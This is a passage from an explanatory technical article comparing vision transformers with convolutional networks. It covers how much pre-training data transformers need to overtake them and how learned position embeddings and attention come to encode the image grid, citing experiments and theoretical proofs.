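Without pre-training, the MLP is far behind the convolutional network. It is also 36 points behind the small pixel transformer on CIFAR-100. The training recipes differ, but a gap this large is informative because neither the MLP nor the transformer starts with any knowledge of the grid. Locality therefore cannot explain the gap, but weight sharing probably explains a good part of it. Once a transformer's position embeddings encode where each pixel is, a single attention head can attend to the pixel to the left of any position in the image, whereas an MLP has to learn that relation separately at every position.

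Pre-training on about 12 million images raised the MLP's accuracy above that of the convolutional network on both CIFAR datasets, though the convolutional network had no pre-training. On ImageNet-1k, the MLP remained far behind. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that MLPs struggle with fine distinctions between classes, and that the reduced resolution of the MLP's images makes this worse (ResNet18 had full-sized images).

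Even with so many images, the MLP depended heavily on data augmentation, which consisted of random flips, crops and blends of two images. When Bachmann and colleagues pre-trained a smaller MLP without augmentation, it reached 43.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning, compared with 76.4% when they pre-trained it with augmentation. A crop moves an object within the frame but keeps its label, so each cropped copy gives the network an example of translation invariance. Part of what these networks learned about space therefore came from the researchers' choice of augmentations. The same is true of the pixel transformers, which also trained on augmented images.

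## How much data vision transformers need to overtake convolutional networks

The claim that ViTs overtake convolutional networks once they have enough data rests mainly on three experiments by Dosovitskiy and colleagues. They compared ViTs with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks introduced in 2015. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) had already adapted ResNets for pre-training on very large datasets, and its largest model was the one ViTs had to outperform.

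### Three pre-training datasets

In the first experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained ViTs on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1k. For the smaller datasets, they tuned three settings that limit overfitting, where a model fits peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning. The number after the slash is the patch's side length in pixels, and the bottom row shows the ResNet that Kolesnikov and colleagues trained on the same three datasets.

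| Model | Weights | ImageNet-1k (1.3 million) | ImageNet-21k (14 million) | JFT-300M (303 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88 million | 73.38% | 81.28% | 80.73% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 77.91% | 83.97% | 84.15% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 76.53% | 85.15% | 87.12% |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | not tested | 85.13% | 88.04% |
| ResNet152x4 | 928 million | 81.30% | 85.39% | 87.54% |

On the smallest dataset, the ResNet beats the best ViT by 3.4 points, and the Large ViT does worse than the Base ViT. On the largest dataset, the Huge ViT does best. The smallest ViT does no better with JFT-300M than with ImageNet-21k, so extra data helps only if the model is large enough to use it.

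The best-known figures from the paper are slightly higher because they come from fine-tuning on larger images and averaging the weights over training steps. After pre-training on JFT-300M, ViT-H/14 reached 88.55% and ViT-L/16 reached 87.76%, compared with 87.54% for the ResNet. ViT-L/16 reached 85.30% when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k instead.

With 14 million pre-training images, ViT-L/16 and the large ResNet are tied on ImageNet accuracy (85.30% against 85.39%), so the usual summary that ViTs are already ahead at this scale does not hold for ImageNet. The ViT is ahead by 0.2 to 2.1 points on the other five benchmarks that both papers report. Even with JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 only ties with the ResNet on two of the seven benchmarks. Its clearest advantage was that pre-training took less compute, 680 core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips compared with 9,900 for the ResNet. But the ResNet made 40 passes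 over the data and the ViT made 14, so this difference is not due to architecture alone.

### Subsets of JFT-300M

The three datasets differ in their classes and image quality as well as their size. For the second experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore drew random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M and trained on these and on the full set. They used the same training settings throughout and added no regularisation for the smaller subsets, to measure "intrinsic model properties". To save computation, they froze each network instead of fine-tuning it, and fitted a linear classifier to its features using a few labelled ImageNet images per class.

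ViT-B/32 and ResNet50 need similar amounts of computation per image. The ViT performed much worse than the ResNet when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. The much larger ViT-L/16 and ResNet152x2 showed the same pattern, so in both pairs the ViT overtook the ResNet somewhere between 9 and 90 million images. The ResNets' performance levelled off sooner as the data grew.

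### Equal compute

The third experiment kept the dataset at the full JFT-300M and varied the amount of computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained seven ResNets, six ViTs and five hybrids, in which part of a ResNet processes the image first and a ViT takes the resulting feature map in place of raw patches. On average over five benchmarks, a ViT needed about two to four times less computation than a ResNet for the same accuracy. The table gives the cheapest model of each kind that came close to 85% or 87% on ImageNet, with its pre-training cost in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations):

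| | Near 85% | Near 87% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 563 (84.97%) | 3,306 (87.22%) |
| ViT | 196 (84.37%) | 1,567 (87.12%) |
| Hybrid | 106 (84.90%) | 1,668 (87.12%) |

The hybrid needs the least compute to reach the lower accuracy, but at the higher one it needs slightly more than the plain ViT and is no more accurate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found this surprising because they had expected convolutional processing of local features to help models of any size. Large ViTs may learn to do the same local processing themselves, or they may reach the same accuracy another way.

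### How to read a crossover

Statisticians distinguish between two sources of a model's error, bias and variance. Bias, in this narrower sense, is error that remains however much data there is, because the model cannot fit the true pattern. Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and it shrinks as the set grows. Built-in assumptions reduce variance by ruling out many wrong solutions, but add bias if they are slightly false. A more flexible model has less bias and more variance, so its accuracy is lower on small datasets and levels off later as data grow.

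The two error curves below are made up to show the effect. With *n* million training images, suppose that

$$\text{convolutional error} = 20 + \frac{24}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{transformer error} = 14 + \frac{60}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{(in \%)}.$$

| Images (invented example) | 4 million | 9 million | 36 million | 100 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 32% | 28% | 24% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
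| Transformer | 44% | 34% | 24% | 20% | 17% |

The curves cross at 36 million images, but that number is sensitive to the choice of models and training methods. If a better training method reduced the transformer's 60 to 42, the crossover would move to 9 million. If a better convolutional network reduced the 20 to 14, the transformer would keep closing the gap but never overtake. There is therefore no single amount of data that transformers need to overtake convolutional networks.

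Real curves are also harder to extend than these invented ones. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, describe three stages of learning. A model starts out barely better than guessing, improves quickly, and then settles into a power law, where the error above its floor (the reducible error) falls as a fixed power of the amount of data. They pre-trained ViT-B/16 on JFT-300M and found that powers from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted the curve almost equally well up to 500 million examples. Doubling the data removes 15% of the reducible error if the power is −0.24 and 24% if it is −0.40. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 gave much better predictions for one to two billion examples, so extending the best-fitting curve would have underestimated the ViT.

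Variance may not fully explain the slow start. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, trained ViTs on shrinking subsets of a small dataset with heavy data augmentation. As the subsets shrank, error rose on both the training images and new images, even with only 2% of the data, whereas overfitting should have kept the training error low. Park and Kim attribute this to optimisation. Early in training, the ViT's loss surface (its error as a function of its weights) curves downwards in many directions, which makes good weights harder to find. Larger datasets reduced this effect, and ResNets showed little of it. However, if the number of passes through the data stays fixed, a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, which alone could raise the training error.

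This is compatible with Dosovitskiy and colleagues' finding that ViTs overfit more than ResNets on the smaller JFT subsets. They added no regularisation in those experiments, and heavy augmentation can turn overfitting into underfitting. The transformer needs more data in both cases, but overfitting and underfitting have different remedies.

### What else varied in these experiments

Using the same settings for every subset probably worked against the ViTs. For JFT-300M, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used no dropout, a technique that limits overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. For ImageNet-1k they used dropout and three times as much weight decay, and they report that strong regularisation was key there. A ViT trained on 9 million images with settings meant for 303 million is therefore at a disadvantage that a practitioner would remove. Better training recipes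 have since moved the crossover a long way. The unusual choice of optimiser did not hurt the ResNets, which performed slightly better on average with it than with the standard one.

The first experiment has a different problem because the amount of training grew along with the dataset. ViT-B/16 made 300 passes over ImageNet-1k, 90 over ImageNet-21k and 7 over JFT-300M, or about 0.4, 1.3 and 2.1 billion images respectively, counting repeats. Some of its improvement may come from longer training rather than more varied data.

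Li, Xie and Cubuk (2024), in *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, separated the effect of dataset size from that of training length. CLIP trains a network to match images with their captions, and the network can then classify a new image by comparing it with the names of the classes. When models made a single pass over each dataset, the familiar crossover appeared, with ResNet-50 ahead when there were few image-caption pairs and ViT-B/32 ahead when there were many. The researchers then gave every model 3.4 billion training samples and varied only how many of these were distinct, starting at 10 million. ViT-B/32 now had the best accuracy at every dataset size, so the crossover came from the length of training. This probably doesn't carry over fully to the JFT subsets, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues recorded each model's best result during training, and more passes would not have helped a ViT that was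 already overfitting. Captions also contain more information than class labels, which may delay overfitting in CLIP.

Patch size also matters. *ViTamin* (2024), another study of training on images and captions, compared ViTs with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. ConvNeXt beat ViTs with 32-pixel patches but lost to those with 16-pixel patches at every model size and every amount of data tested, from 128 million to 1.28 billion samples. The ViT in the best-known crossover from 2020 used 32-pixel patches, which made the computation it needed comparable to ResNet50's.

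The 2020 scaling experiments used only ResNets as convolutional baselines, so they show when ViTs overtake ResNets, but not whether ViTs overtake newer convolutional networks. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) finds no strong evidence that ViTs do "when evaluated fairly".

Finally, an automatic system assigned the labels in JFT-300M, and Kolesnikov and colleagues estimate that about 20% of them are noisy. A flexible model such as a vision transformer may need more examples to average out these errors. If so, vision transformers would overtake convolutional networks with less data when the labels are cleaner. Testing this requires other datasets because JFT-300M is private.

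### Crossovers on public data

Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, repeated the comparison between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k. Their convolutional networks included RegNetY, a more recent design than ResNet. They used the same augmentation for all networks and trained for up to 400 passes over ImageNet-1k.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1k only | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k |
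|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| RegNetY-16GF | 83.7% | 84.4% |

The ViT overtakes the ResNet, as in the original experiments, but stays behind RegNetY. Its deficit on ImageNet-1k is only 0.3 points, far less than in 2020, which shows how much the training method matters. Oddly, the ResNet does not benefit from ten times as much data, whereas the ResNet of Kolesnikov and colleagues gained 4.1 points from the same change. Their model was about 14 times larger, and they found that more data can even hurt unless the model grows too. The ViT may therefore outperform ResNet-200 partly because the ResNet is small.

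In *Towards Flexible Inductive Bias via Progressive Reparameterization Scheduling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained networks from scratch on random fractions of ImageNet-1k, the most direct public counterpart to the JFT subsets. They used the heavy augmentation of DeiT, a 2020 recipe for training ViTs without extra data. DeiT-Ti is a small ViT with 5 million weights, and ResNet-18 has 11.6 million.

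| Share of ImageNet-1k | Images | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,000 | 6.4% | 13.9% |
| 5% | 64,000 | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| 10% | 130,000 | 38.6% | 52.2% |
| 50% | 640,000 | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| 100% | 1.3 million | 72.2% | 69.5% |

The curves cross just below 640,000 images. In the JFT experiment, the ViT was still far behind with 9 million, 14 times as many. The two experiments also differ in model size, patch size, labels and how they measure accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the shift is due to augmentation. The recipe was also designed for ViTs, and a network as small as ResNet-18 may not benefit from it. Still, the result shows, on images anyone can download, that a ViT can beat a convolutional network without tens of millions of images.

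Lee and colleagues also tested transformers with some convolutional structure added. ResT, which contains convolutional layers, passed ResNet-18 with 5% of ImageNet-1k (42.9% against 42.0%). ConViT, whose attention starts out imitating convolution but can change during training, was still 9 points behind with 10% of the data and ahead with 50%. This fits the account above, in which transformers with stronger built-in assumptions need less data to overtake convolutional networks.

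In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks, many of them on subsets of ImageNet and of EcoSet, another public dataset. They measured how well each network's internal activity and errors matched those of primates viewing the same images, rather than its accuracy. ResNets did fairly well even before training. ViTs started lower and needed more data, but the architectures then converged, with no clear crossover. ConvNeXt started as slowly as the ViTs even though it is a convolutional network, so a slow start doesn't prove that a model lacks locality and weight sharing. Differences in training may partly explain the slow starts, because ConvNeXt and the ViTs each had their own modern training recipe while the other networks shared an older one.

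### What a crossover does not show about spatial structure

When a ViT overtakes a ResNet at 90 million images, it has not necessarily learned locality and translation equivariance from the data, because there are other ways to make fewer mistakes on the test images.

One way a vision transformer could use more data is to learn each pattern separately in every place where it occurs. JFT-300M has about 17,000 images per class on average. If the main object were equally likely to be centred on any of 196 patches, there would be about 86 examples of each class at each position, compared with about seven in ImageNet-1k. A model could learn from those 86 examples what a cat looks like at each position without learning that position is irrelevant. It would do well on test photographs that resemble the training set, and its lack of equivariance would show up only when cats appeared in unusual places.

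A vision transformer can also improve by getting better at recognising the contents of individual patches. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position embeddings from ViT-B/16, its accuracy with five labelled images per class fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%. Nguyen and colleagues also found a small loss in their later test.

Their results on individual tasks also suggest that a model can become more accurate without learning more about space. Pre-training ViT-L/16 on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet-21k raised its accuracy at counting objects in computer-generated scenes from 70.3% to 86.4%. Its score for locating a simple shape stayed about the same (74.7% and 74.5%), and its score for identifying the shape's orientation fell from 64.9% to 60.5%. The model had only 1,000 examples to learn each task, so small differences mean little, but if it had mainly learned about position from twenty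 times more data, the effect should have been visible in these scores.

Whether a ViT overtakes a convolutional network can also depend on how precisely the task requires the model to locate things. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a convolutional network and a ViT on the same 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans. The ViT was better at classifying scans and finding similar ones. The convolutional network was better at detecting abnormalities and, on average across 34 datasets, at segmentation, which means outlining organs or tumours.

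*Supervision, Not Architecture* (2026) compares the two designs on an even more local task, finding the same physical point in two photographs of a scene. Trained on the same images for the same number of steps, the transformer reached a matching accuracy of 0.282 and the convolutional network 0.304. A version of the transformer that kept the full image resolution scored 0.426 when only the lighting changed between the photographs, higher than the best convolutional baseline at 0.395. When the camera moved, shifting every point within the image, that version scored 0.177, the lowest of all the models.

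## How position embeddings come to encode the image grid

A ViT's position embeddings start as random vectors, so the model must have learned any grid structure they show after training. *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026) plots the similarity of every pair of embeddings before training, and the plot looks like random noise, except that each embedding matches itself. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches close together in the image tend to have similar embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. On larger grids, the similarity sometimes also rises and falls in waves.

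### Reading a similarity map

The measure in these plots is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(p_i, p_j) = \frac{p_i \cdot p_j}{\lVert p_i \rVert \, \lVert p_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random vectors of 1,024 numbers, the size used in ViT-Large, usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0.

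Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted the position embeddings of ViT-L/32, which cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Their figure has 49 small maps, one per patch, each showing how similar that patch's position embedding is to all 49. A typical map has a bright area around the patch and fainter bands along its row and column.

A simple construction produces this pattern. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a vector for its row and a vector for its column, all of length 1, with row vectors at right angles to column vectors. The cosine similarity of two patches is then the average of their row similarity and their column similarity. Let the row similarity be 1 for the same row, 0.6 for adjacent rows, 0.2 for rows two apart and 0 beyond that, and likewise for columns. The map around a patch is then:

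| | Same column | 1 column away | 2 columns away | 3 columns away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same row | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 row away | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 rows away | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 rows away | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A patch three columns away in the same row has a higher similarity (0.5) than a nearer patch two rows and one column away (0.4). Real maps are noisier, and their exact pattern depends on the training settings.

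Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried building spatial structure into the model by hand. In one version, half of each position embedding encoded the row and the other half the column, so patches in the same row had similar embeddings from the start. In another, the attention scores depended on the offset between two patches in reading order. Both versions reached 64.0% accuracy on ImageNet with five labelled images per class, against 64.2% for ordinary embeddings. Adding the embeddings again in every layer also made little difference, with accuracies between 64.0% and 64.3%.

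"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" suggests that hand-designed 2D position embeddings don't improve accuracy because the model learns the grid anyway, and that this is easy with only 14 by 14 positions. But removing position embeddings altogether lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points, so even a much better encoding would have had little room to help.

### How training can pull embeddings together

Position embeddings influence attention through the scores. Let *M* be the product of a head's query and key matrices. Leaving out scaling and layer normalisation, the score between a token with content *x*ᵢ and position *p*ᵢ and a token with content *x*ⱼ and position *p*ⱼ is

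$$(x_i + p_i)^T M (x_j + p_j) = x_i^T M x_j + x_i^T M p_j + p_i^T M x_j + p_i^T M p_j .$$

The last term depends only on the two positions, so it is the same in every image. To see when training raises it, write the output for token *i* as the average $o_i = \sum_j S_{ij} v_j$, where $S_{ij}$ are the attention weights and $v_j$ the values. Raising the score $A_{ij}$ changes this output by

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial A_{ij}} = S_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i).$$

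Gradient descent therefore raises a score when moving the output towards *v*ⱼ would reduce the error. In a single image this may be a coincidence, but over many images the coincidences tend to cancel, and the position term grows for pairs of patches where one regularly helps the model interpret the other.

If *M* is the identity matrix, the position term is the dot product of *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, and raising it moves each embedding a small step in the direction of the other. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0. A step of 0.1 turns them into (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), which have a dot product of 0.2. Neighbouring patches in a photograph often show parts of the same object, so training should move their position embeddings towards each other more than those of distant patches.

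In a real ViT, *M* is learned too, so training can raise the position term by changing only *M*, and can store the grid there rather than in the embeddings. Neighbouring patches may still develop similar embeddings, because the update to *p*ᵢ is a weighted sum of the vectors *Mp*ⱼ for the patches that token *i* should attend to. Neighbours usually benefit from attending to the same places, so they receive similar updates.

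### A dataset with hidden groups

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, proved that in a simplified setting gradient descent learns which patches belong together. Their artificial images have *D* patches, each a vector of *d* numbers. A partition that is the same for all images divides the patches into *L* groups $S_1, \dots, S_L$ of *C* patches each. The model receives no information about this partition.

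Each image has a label *y* of +1 or −1. To create an image, they pick one group at random and put the same feature, a vector *w*\*, into all its patches, with the sign of the label. The other patches get the feature only occasionally and with a random sign:

$$X_j = y\,w^* + \text{noise} \;\text{ in the chosen group}, \qquad X_j = \delta_j\,w^* + \text{noise} \;\text{ elsewhere}.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is +1 or −1, each with small probability *q*/2, and otherwise 0. The settings ensure that these stray features outnumber the informative ones. In a photograph, the chosen group might be the patches that show a dog's nose, and the stray features would be misleading details in the background.

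Suppose there are 16 patches and the groups are the four quadrants of a 4 by 4 grid. Numbered in reading order, the top left group is {1, 2, 5, 6}. An image with the label +1 might look like this, with + and − for the feature and its negative:

| | Columns 1 and 2 | Columns 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | + + | − 0 |
| Row 2 | + + | − − |
| Row 3 | − 0 | − 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 + | 0 − |

The correct rule, *f*\*, sums each group separately and ignores any group whose total has an absolute value of 0.9*C* (3.6 here) or less. Only the top left group passes, with a total of 4, so the label is +1. Summing all 16 patches instead gives −1, which has the wrong sign.

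### Why adding up the patches fails

A generalised linear model computes one weighted sum over all patches and applies some function *φ* to it. Jelassi and colleagues prove that every such model is wrong on at least one image in eight:

$$g(X) = \phi\Big(\sum_{j} w_j \cdot X_j\Big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}\big[f^*(X)\,g(X) \le 0\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

In the toy case, equal weights can give two images with different labels the same sum. If an image has the label 1, its chosen group contributes 4, and if its stray features contribute −5, the sum is −1. An image with the label −1 whose stray features add up to 3 has the same sum, because −4 + 3 = −1. The model must therefore give both images the same label, whatever *φ* is. When there are many patches, the two kinds of image are about equally common, so the model cannot do well by predicting the more common label.

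### Attention from positions alone

The transformer in the proof has one layer and one head. Its attention weights depend on the position embeddings but not on the content of the image, which Jelassi and colleagues call positional attention:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\exp(A_{ij}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(A_{ir}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad F(X) = \sum_i \sigma\Big(D \sum_j S_{ij}\; v \cdot X_j\Big).$$

The score $A_{ij}$ stands for the dot product of *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, and *v* is a learned vector that should come to detect the feature. The function *σ* raises its input to an odd power of at least 3 and adds a tiny linear term.

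In the toy case, suppose *v* already detects the feature perfectly and *σ* cubes its input. The table shows the average that the patches in each group receive, depending on how much more attention they give to a patch in their own group than to one elsewhere. The last column is the sum of the cubes of the four averages, and its sign is the predicted label.

| Attention to own group | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum of cubes |
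|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as elsewhere | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.001 |
| Twice as much | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.008 |
| Five times as much | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.03 | −0.28 | 0.014 |
| Own group only | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.453 |

The prediction is right only once attention clearly favours the patch's own group. Cubing is also necessary because it gives one group that agrees completely more weight than two that agree partly. Without it, the last row would add up to −0.25.

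Jelassi and colleagues say that a transformer performs patch association if, for every patch *i* in a group $S_\ell$, the *C* embeddings with the largest dot products with *p*ᵢ are exactly those of its group:

$$\text{Top}_C\,\{\,p_i \cdot p_j \,\}_{j=1}^{D} = S_\ell .$$

In the toy case, the four largest dot products of *p*₁ must be those with *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₅ and *p*₆. The definition doesn't depend on distance, so the patches in a group may be scattered all over the image.

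### Why gradient descent finds the groups

A transformer can solve the task without patch association. Jelassi and colleagues construct one in which every group attends almost entirely to the next group. In the toy case, the top left patches would then receive the average of the top right group, −0.75, and so on around the grid. The four averages are the same as before in a different order, so the sum of cubes is still 0.453. In their notation, this transformer *T* satisfies

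$$\mathbb{P}\big[f^*(X)\,T(X) \le 0\big] = d^{-\omega(1)} \quad\text{but}\quad \text{Top}_C\,\{p_i \cdot p_j\}_{j=1}^{D} \cap S_\ell = \emptyset \;\text{ for all } i \in S_\ell ,$$

which means that its error shrinks faster than any power of *d* even though no patch is associated with its own group.

This construction doesn't quite fit the definition, because it treats the scores as numbers that can be chosen freely. If they were dot products between embeddings, the longest embedding's dot product with itself would be at least as large as its dot product with any other embedding, so at least one patch would be associated with a member of its own group. Separate query and key matrices remove this obstacle, but then similar embeddings no longer imply high attention. Even so, low error alone doesn't require attention within groups.

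Gradient descent nevertheless arrives at the groups. If the number of training images is a large enough power of *d* and training starts from small random values, then with high probability

$$\text{Top}_C\,\{A_{ij}\}_{j=1}^{D} = S_\ell \;\text{ for all } i \in S_\ell, \qquad \mathbb{P}\big[f^*(X)\,F(X) > 0\big] \ge 1 - o(1),$$

where *o*(1) is an error that vanishes as the problem grows. The proof begins with an idealised version that has unlimited data and a vector *v* that already points along *w*\*. By symmetry, all scores within groups then share one value, *γ*, and all scores between groups share another, *ρ*, so training changes only these two numbers and the length of *v*.

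At first, *v* grows while attention stays nearly uniform. The model is then effectively linear, and adding up all the patches cannot solve the task, so the error can keep falling only if attention changes. Next, *γ* grows much faster than *ρ*, because patches in the chosen group always agree in sign with one another and with the label, while patches elsewhere agree only by chance. Once attention favours the groups, *v* grows again and the error falls towards zero. The last part of the proof shows that a model with limited data and a random start stays close to this path.

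The theorem is about separate groups with sharp borders. In the toy case, patches 2 and 3 are neighbours, but patch association requires the model to put them in different groups. In trained ViTs, the similarity between position embeddings fades gradually with distance. Overlapping groups might account for this. If the informative feature could fill any 2 by 2 window, two patches side by side in the middle of the grid would share two windows, diagonal neighbours would share one, and patches further apart would share none. The theorem does not cover overlapping groups, and they would still not explain the bands along rows and columns. Those may come from how photographs are composed, with sky, horizon and ground each filling whole rows.

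### Reusing the groups in a new task

Jelassi and colleagues also prove that knowing the groups reduces the data needed to fine-tune on a new task with the same groups but a different feature. Keeping the attention scores from pre-training and retraining only *v* requires at most polylog(*D*) examples, a power of the logarithm of the number of patches *D*. Any algorithm without knowledge of the groups needs $D^{\Omega(1)}$ examples, a fixed power of *D*, which is much larger when *D* is large.

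This offers another reason why pre-trained ViTs need so few examples for new tasks, besides the usual one that they have already learned useful features such as fur or wheels. But the theorem applies only if the groups carry over exactly. Photographs of centred objects and satellite images probably don't have the same groups, and the proof doesn't cover a partial match. It also gives no constants, so it can't be used to predict how many fewer images a real model would need.

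### Positional attention on real images

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether positional attention is a reasonable simplification by using it in ViTs of ordinary depth. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a dataset of house numbers), a seven-layer model performed about as well with positional attention as with ordinary attention. On ImageNet-1k, a small ViT reached 68.9% accuracy with positional attention and 71.9% with ordinary attention.

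They describe the positional version as competitive, which is fair because it mixes the patches the same way in every image. But its three-point loss is about twice what ViT-Base lost without position embeddings in Nguyen and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it suggests that position and content can largely substitute for each other in determining where a ViT attends, at least for classification.

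### Shuffled CIFAR-100

In another experiment, Jelassi and colleagues cut the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-100 into square blocks and rearranged the blocks the same way in every image. The blocks were between 2 and 32 pixels wide, and the ViT used patches of 2 by 2 pixels. With the smallest blocks, the images no longer had any recognisable structure, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, became much less accurate. The ViT's accuracy stayed the same for every block size.

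They then examined the position embeddings of the ViT trained on the smallest blocks. For each patch, the most similar embeddings belonged to positions scattered over the whole grid. When the researchers moved every position back to where its content had been before the shuffle, these scattered positions clustered around the patch.

Both results were predictable because shuffling whole patches is equivalent to rearranging the random starting embeddings. The experiment therefore could not have failed, but it shows that the pattern comes from relations between patches in the data, wherever those patches sit in the frame. The pixels inside each patch stayed together, so the model kept that small amount of built-in locality.

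### Low error without the pattern

The same paper describes a case in which a ViT succeeds even though its embeddings do not show the structure of the task. Jelassi and colleagues filled every patch with independent Gaussian noise, so no patch carried information about another. They labelled the images with a small convolutional network that had one hidden layer and a cubic activation. The network applied the same function to each group of neighbouring patches, added the results and took the sign. The labelling rule therefore had the group structure that patch association is supposed to recover.

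A one-layer ViT trained on these images reached a small test error, but the dot products between its position embeddings looked random, with no trace of the groups. The researchers do not find this surprising, because the images have no spatial structure. In their theorem's dataset, the patches in the chosen group agree with one another, whereas in these images only the label connects them.

A linear model can also approximate the rule without learning the groups. Suppose the convolutional network has a single filter, and let *G* be its response to one group, so that the label is the sign of the sum of *G*³ over all groups. For Gaussian data, the correlation between *G* and *G*³ is 3/√15, or about 0.77. A linear model that sums *G* instead of *G*³ ignores how the patches are grouped, but with many groups it would still predict about 78% of the labels correctly. This reduces the early pressure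 to find the groups, but it can't explain a small test error.

To get the remaining labels right, the ViT probably had to combine patches by group in some way. An ordinary ViT can do this with random embeddings, because its query and key matrices can direct attention from any position to any other, and the dot products of the embeddings would not show the grouping. The counterexample therefore shows that a ViT can reach low error without a visible pattern in its embeddings, but not whether its attention pattern matched the groups. For the same reason, a ViT with a random-looking similarity map may still have learned the grid.

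### Later proofs about attention and groups

A transformer can learn groups of patches even when the patches are Gaussian. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, whose attention depended only on position, to imitate a convolutional layer that averages its outputs within groups of patches. They prove that the attention weights converge to the correct groups and the values to the correct filters, and that the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of training steps. In a simulation with 36 patches in groups of four, each patch after training gave about a quarter of its attention to each member of its group.

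Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave their transformer the correct output of every filter at every position, which is much more to learn from than the one plus or minus sign per image that the ViT in the counterexample received. They also looked for the groups in the attention weights instead of a similarity map. Their position embeddings were fixed and at right angles to one another, so a similarity map would have been blank throughout training, even though the model learned the groups.

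They repeated the test with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using the first layer of a trained convolutional network as the model to imitate. The transformer recovered most of the groups but missed those at the edge of the image, where nearly all the pixels are blank and the data contain too little information to learn the grouping.

Zhang, Meng and Cao (2025), in *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification*, remove other simplifications. Their attention depends on both content and position, and they train all the parameters together from zero. They object that Jelassi and colleagues train the attention scores directly instead of through query and key matrices, and that *v* starts pointing in the right direction. The first objection is correct, but the second applies only to the idealised version, since the theorem for limited data starts from a random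 *v*.

In their own task, however, the label always depends on the same single patch. The model learns which patch to attend to, which is easier than learning which patches belong together. They prove that nearly all the attention goes to the relevant patch, and that the error after fine-tuning on *n* examples is at most about (*d* + *D*)/*n*. The corresponding figure for a linear model on all the inputs is *dD*/*n*. For 196 patches of 768 numbers each, these figures are 964/*n* and 150,528/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms.

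What a transformer learns about space also depends on the training task. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, extended the dataset of Jelassi and colleagues to training without labels. Each of their images has one large area and several small ones, and different types of image are divided differently. They prove that when a one-layer transformer is trained to fill in hidden patches, it learns to make each patch attend to the patch's own area. When it is trained to recognise two altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), it learns to make all patches, wherever they are in the image, attend mainly to the large area.

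Their measurements on real ViTs agree with this. In the last layer, patches attended to more varied places in a model trained to fill in hidden patches than in models trained by contrastive learning or with labels. A pattern found in one ViT may therefore be absent from another trained differently on the same images.

All these proofs are about single-layer networks. The three later ones keep the position embeddings fixed, so they show how attention can pick out the right patches but not why learned embeddings become similar. Jelassi and colleagues come closer to explaining this because their scores stand for dot products between embeddings, but they train the scores as independent numbers. In a real ViT, changing one embedding changes its dot products with all the others. No one has yet proved that a multi-layer ViT trained on photographs will develop the grid that Dosovitskiy and colleagues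 observed.

### Position and content in trained models

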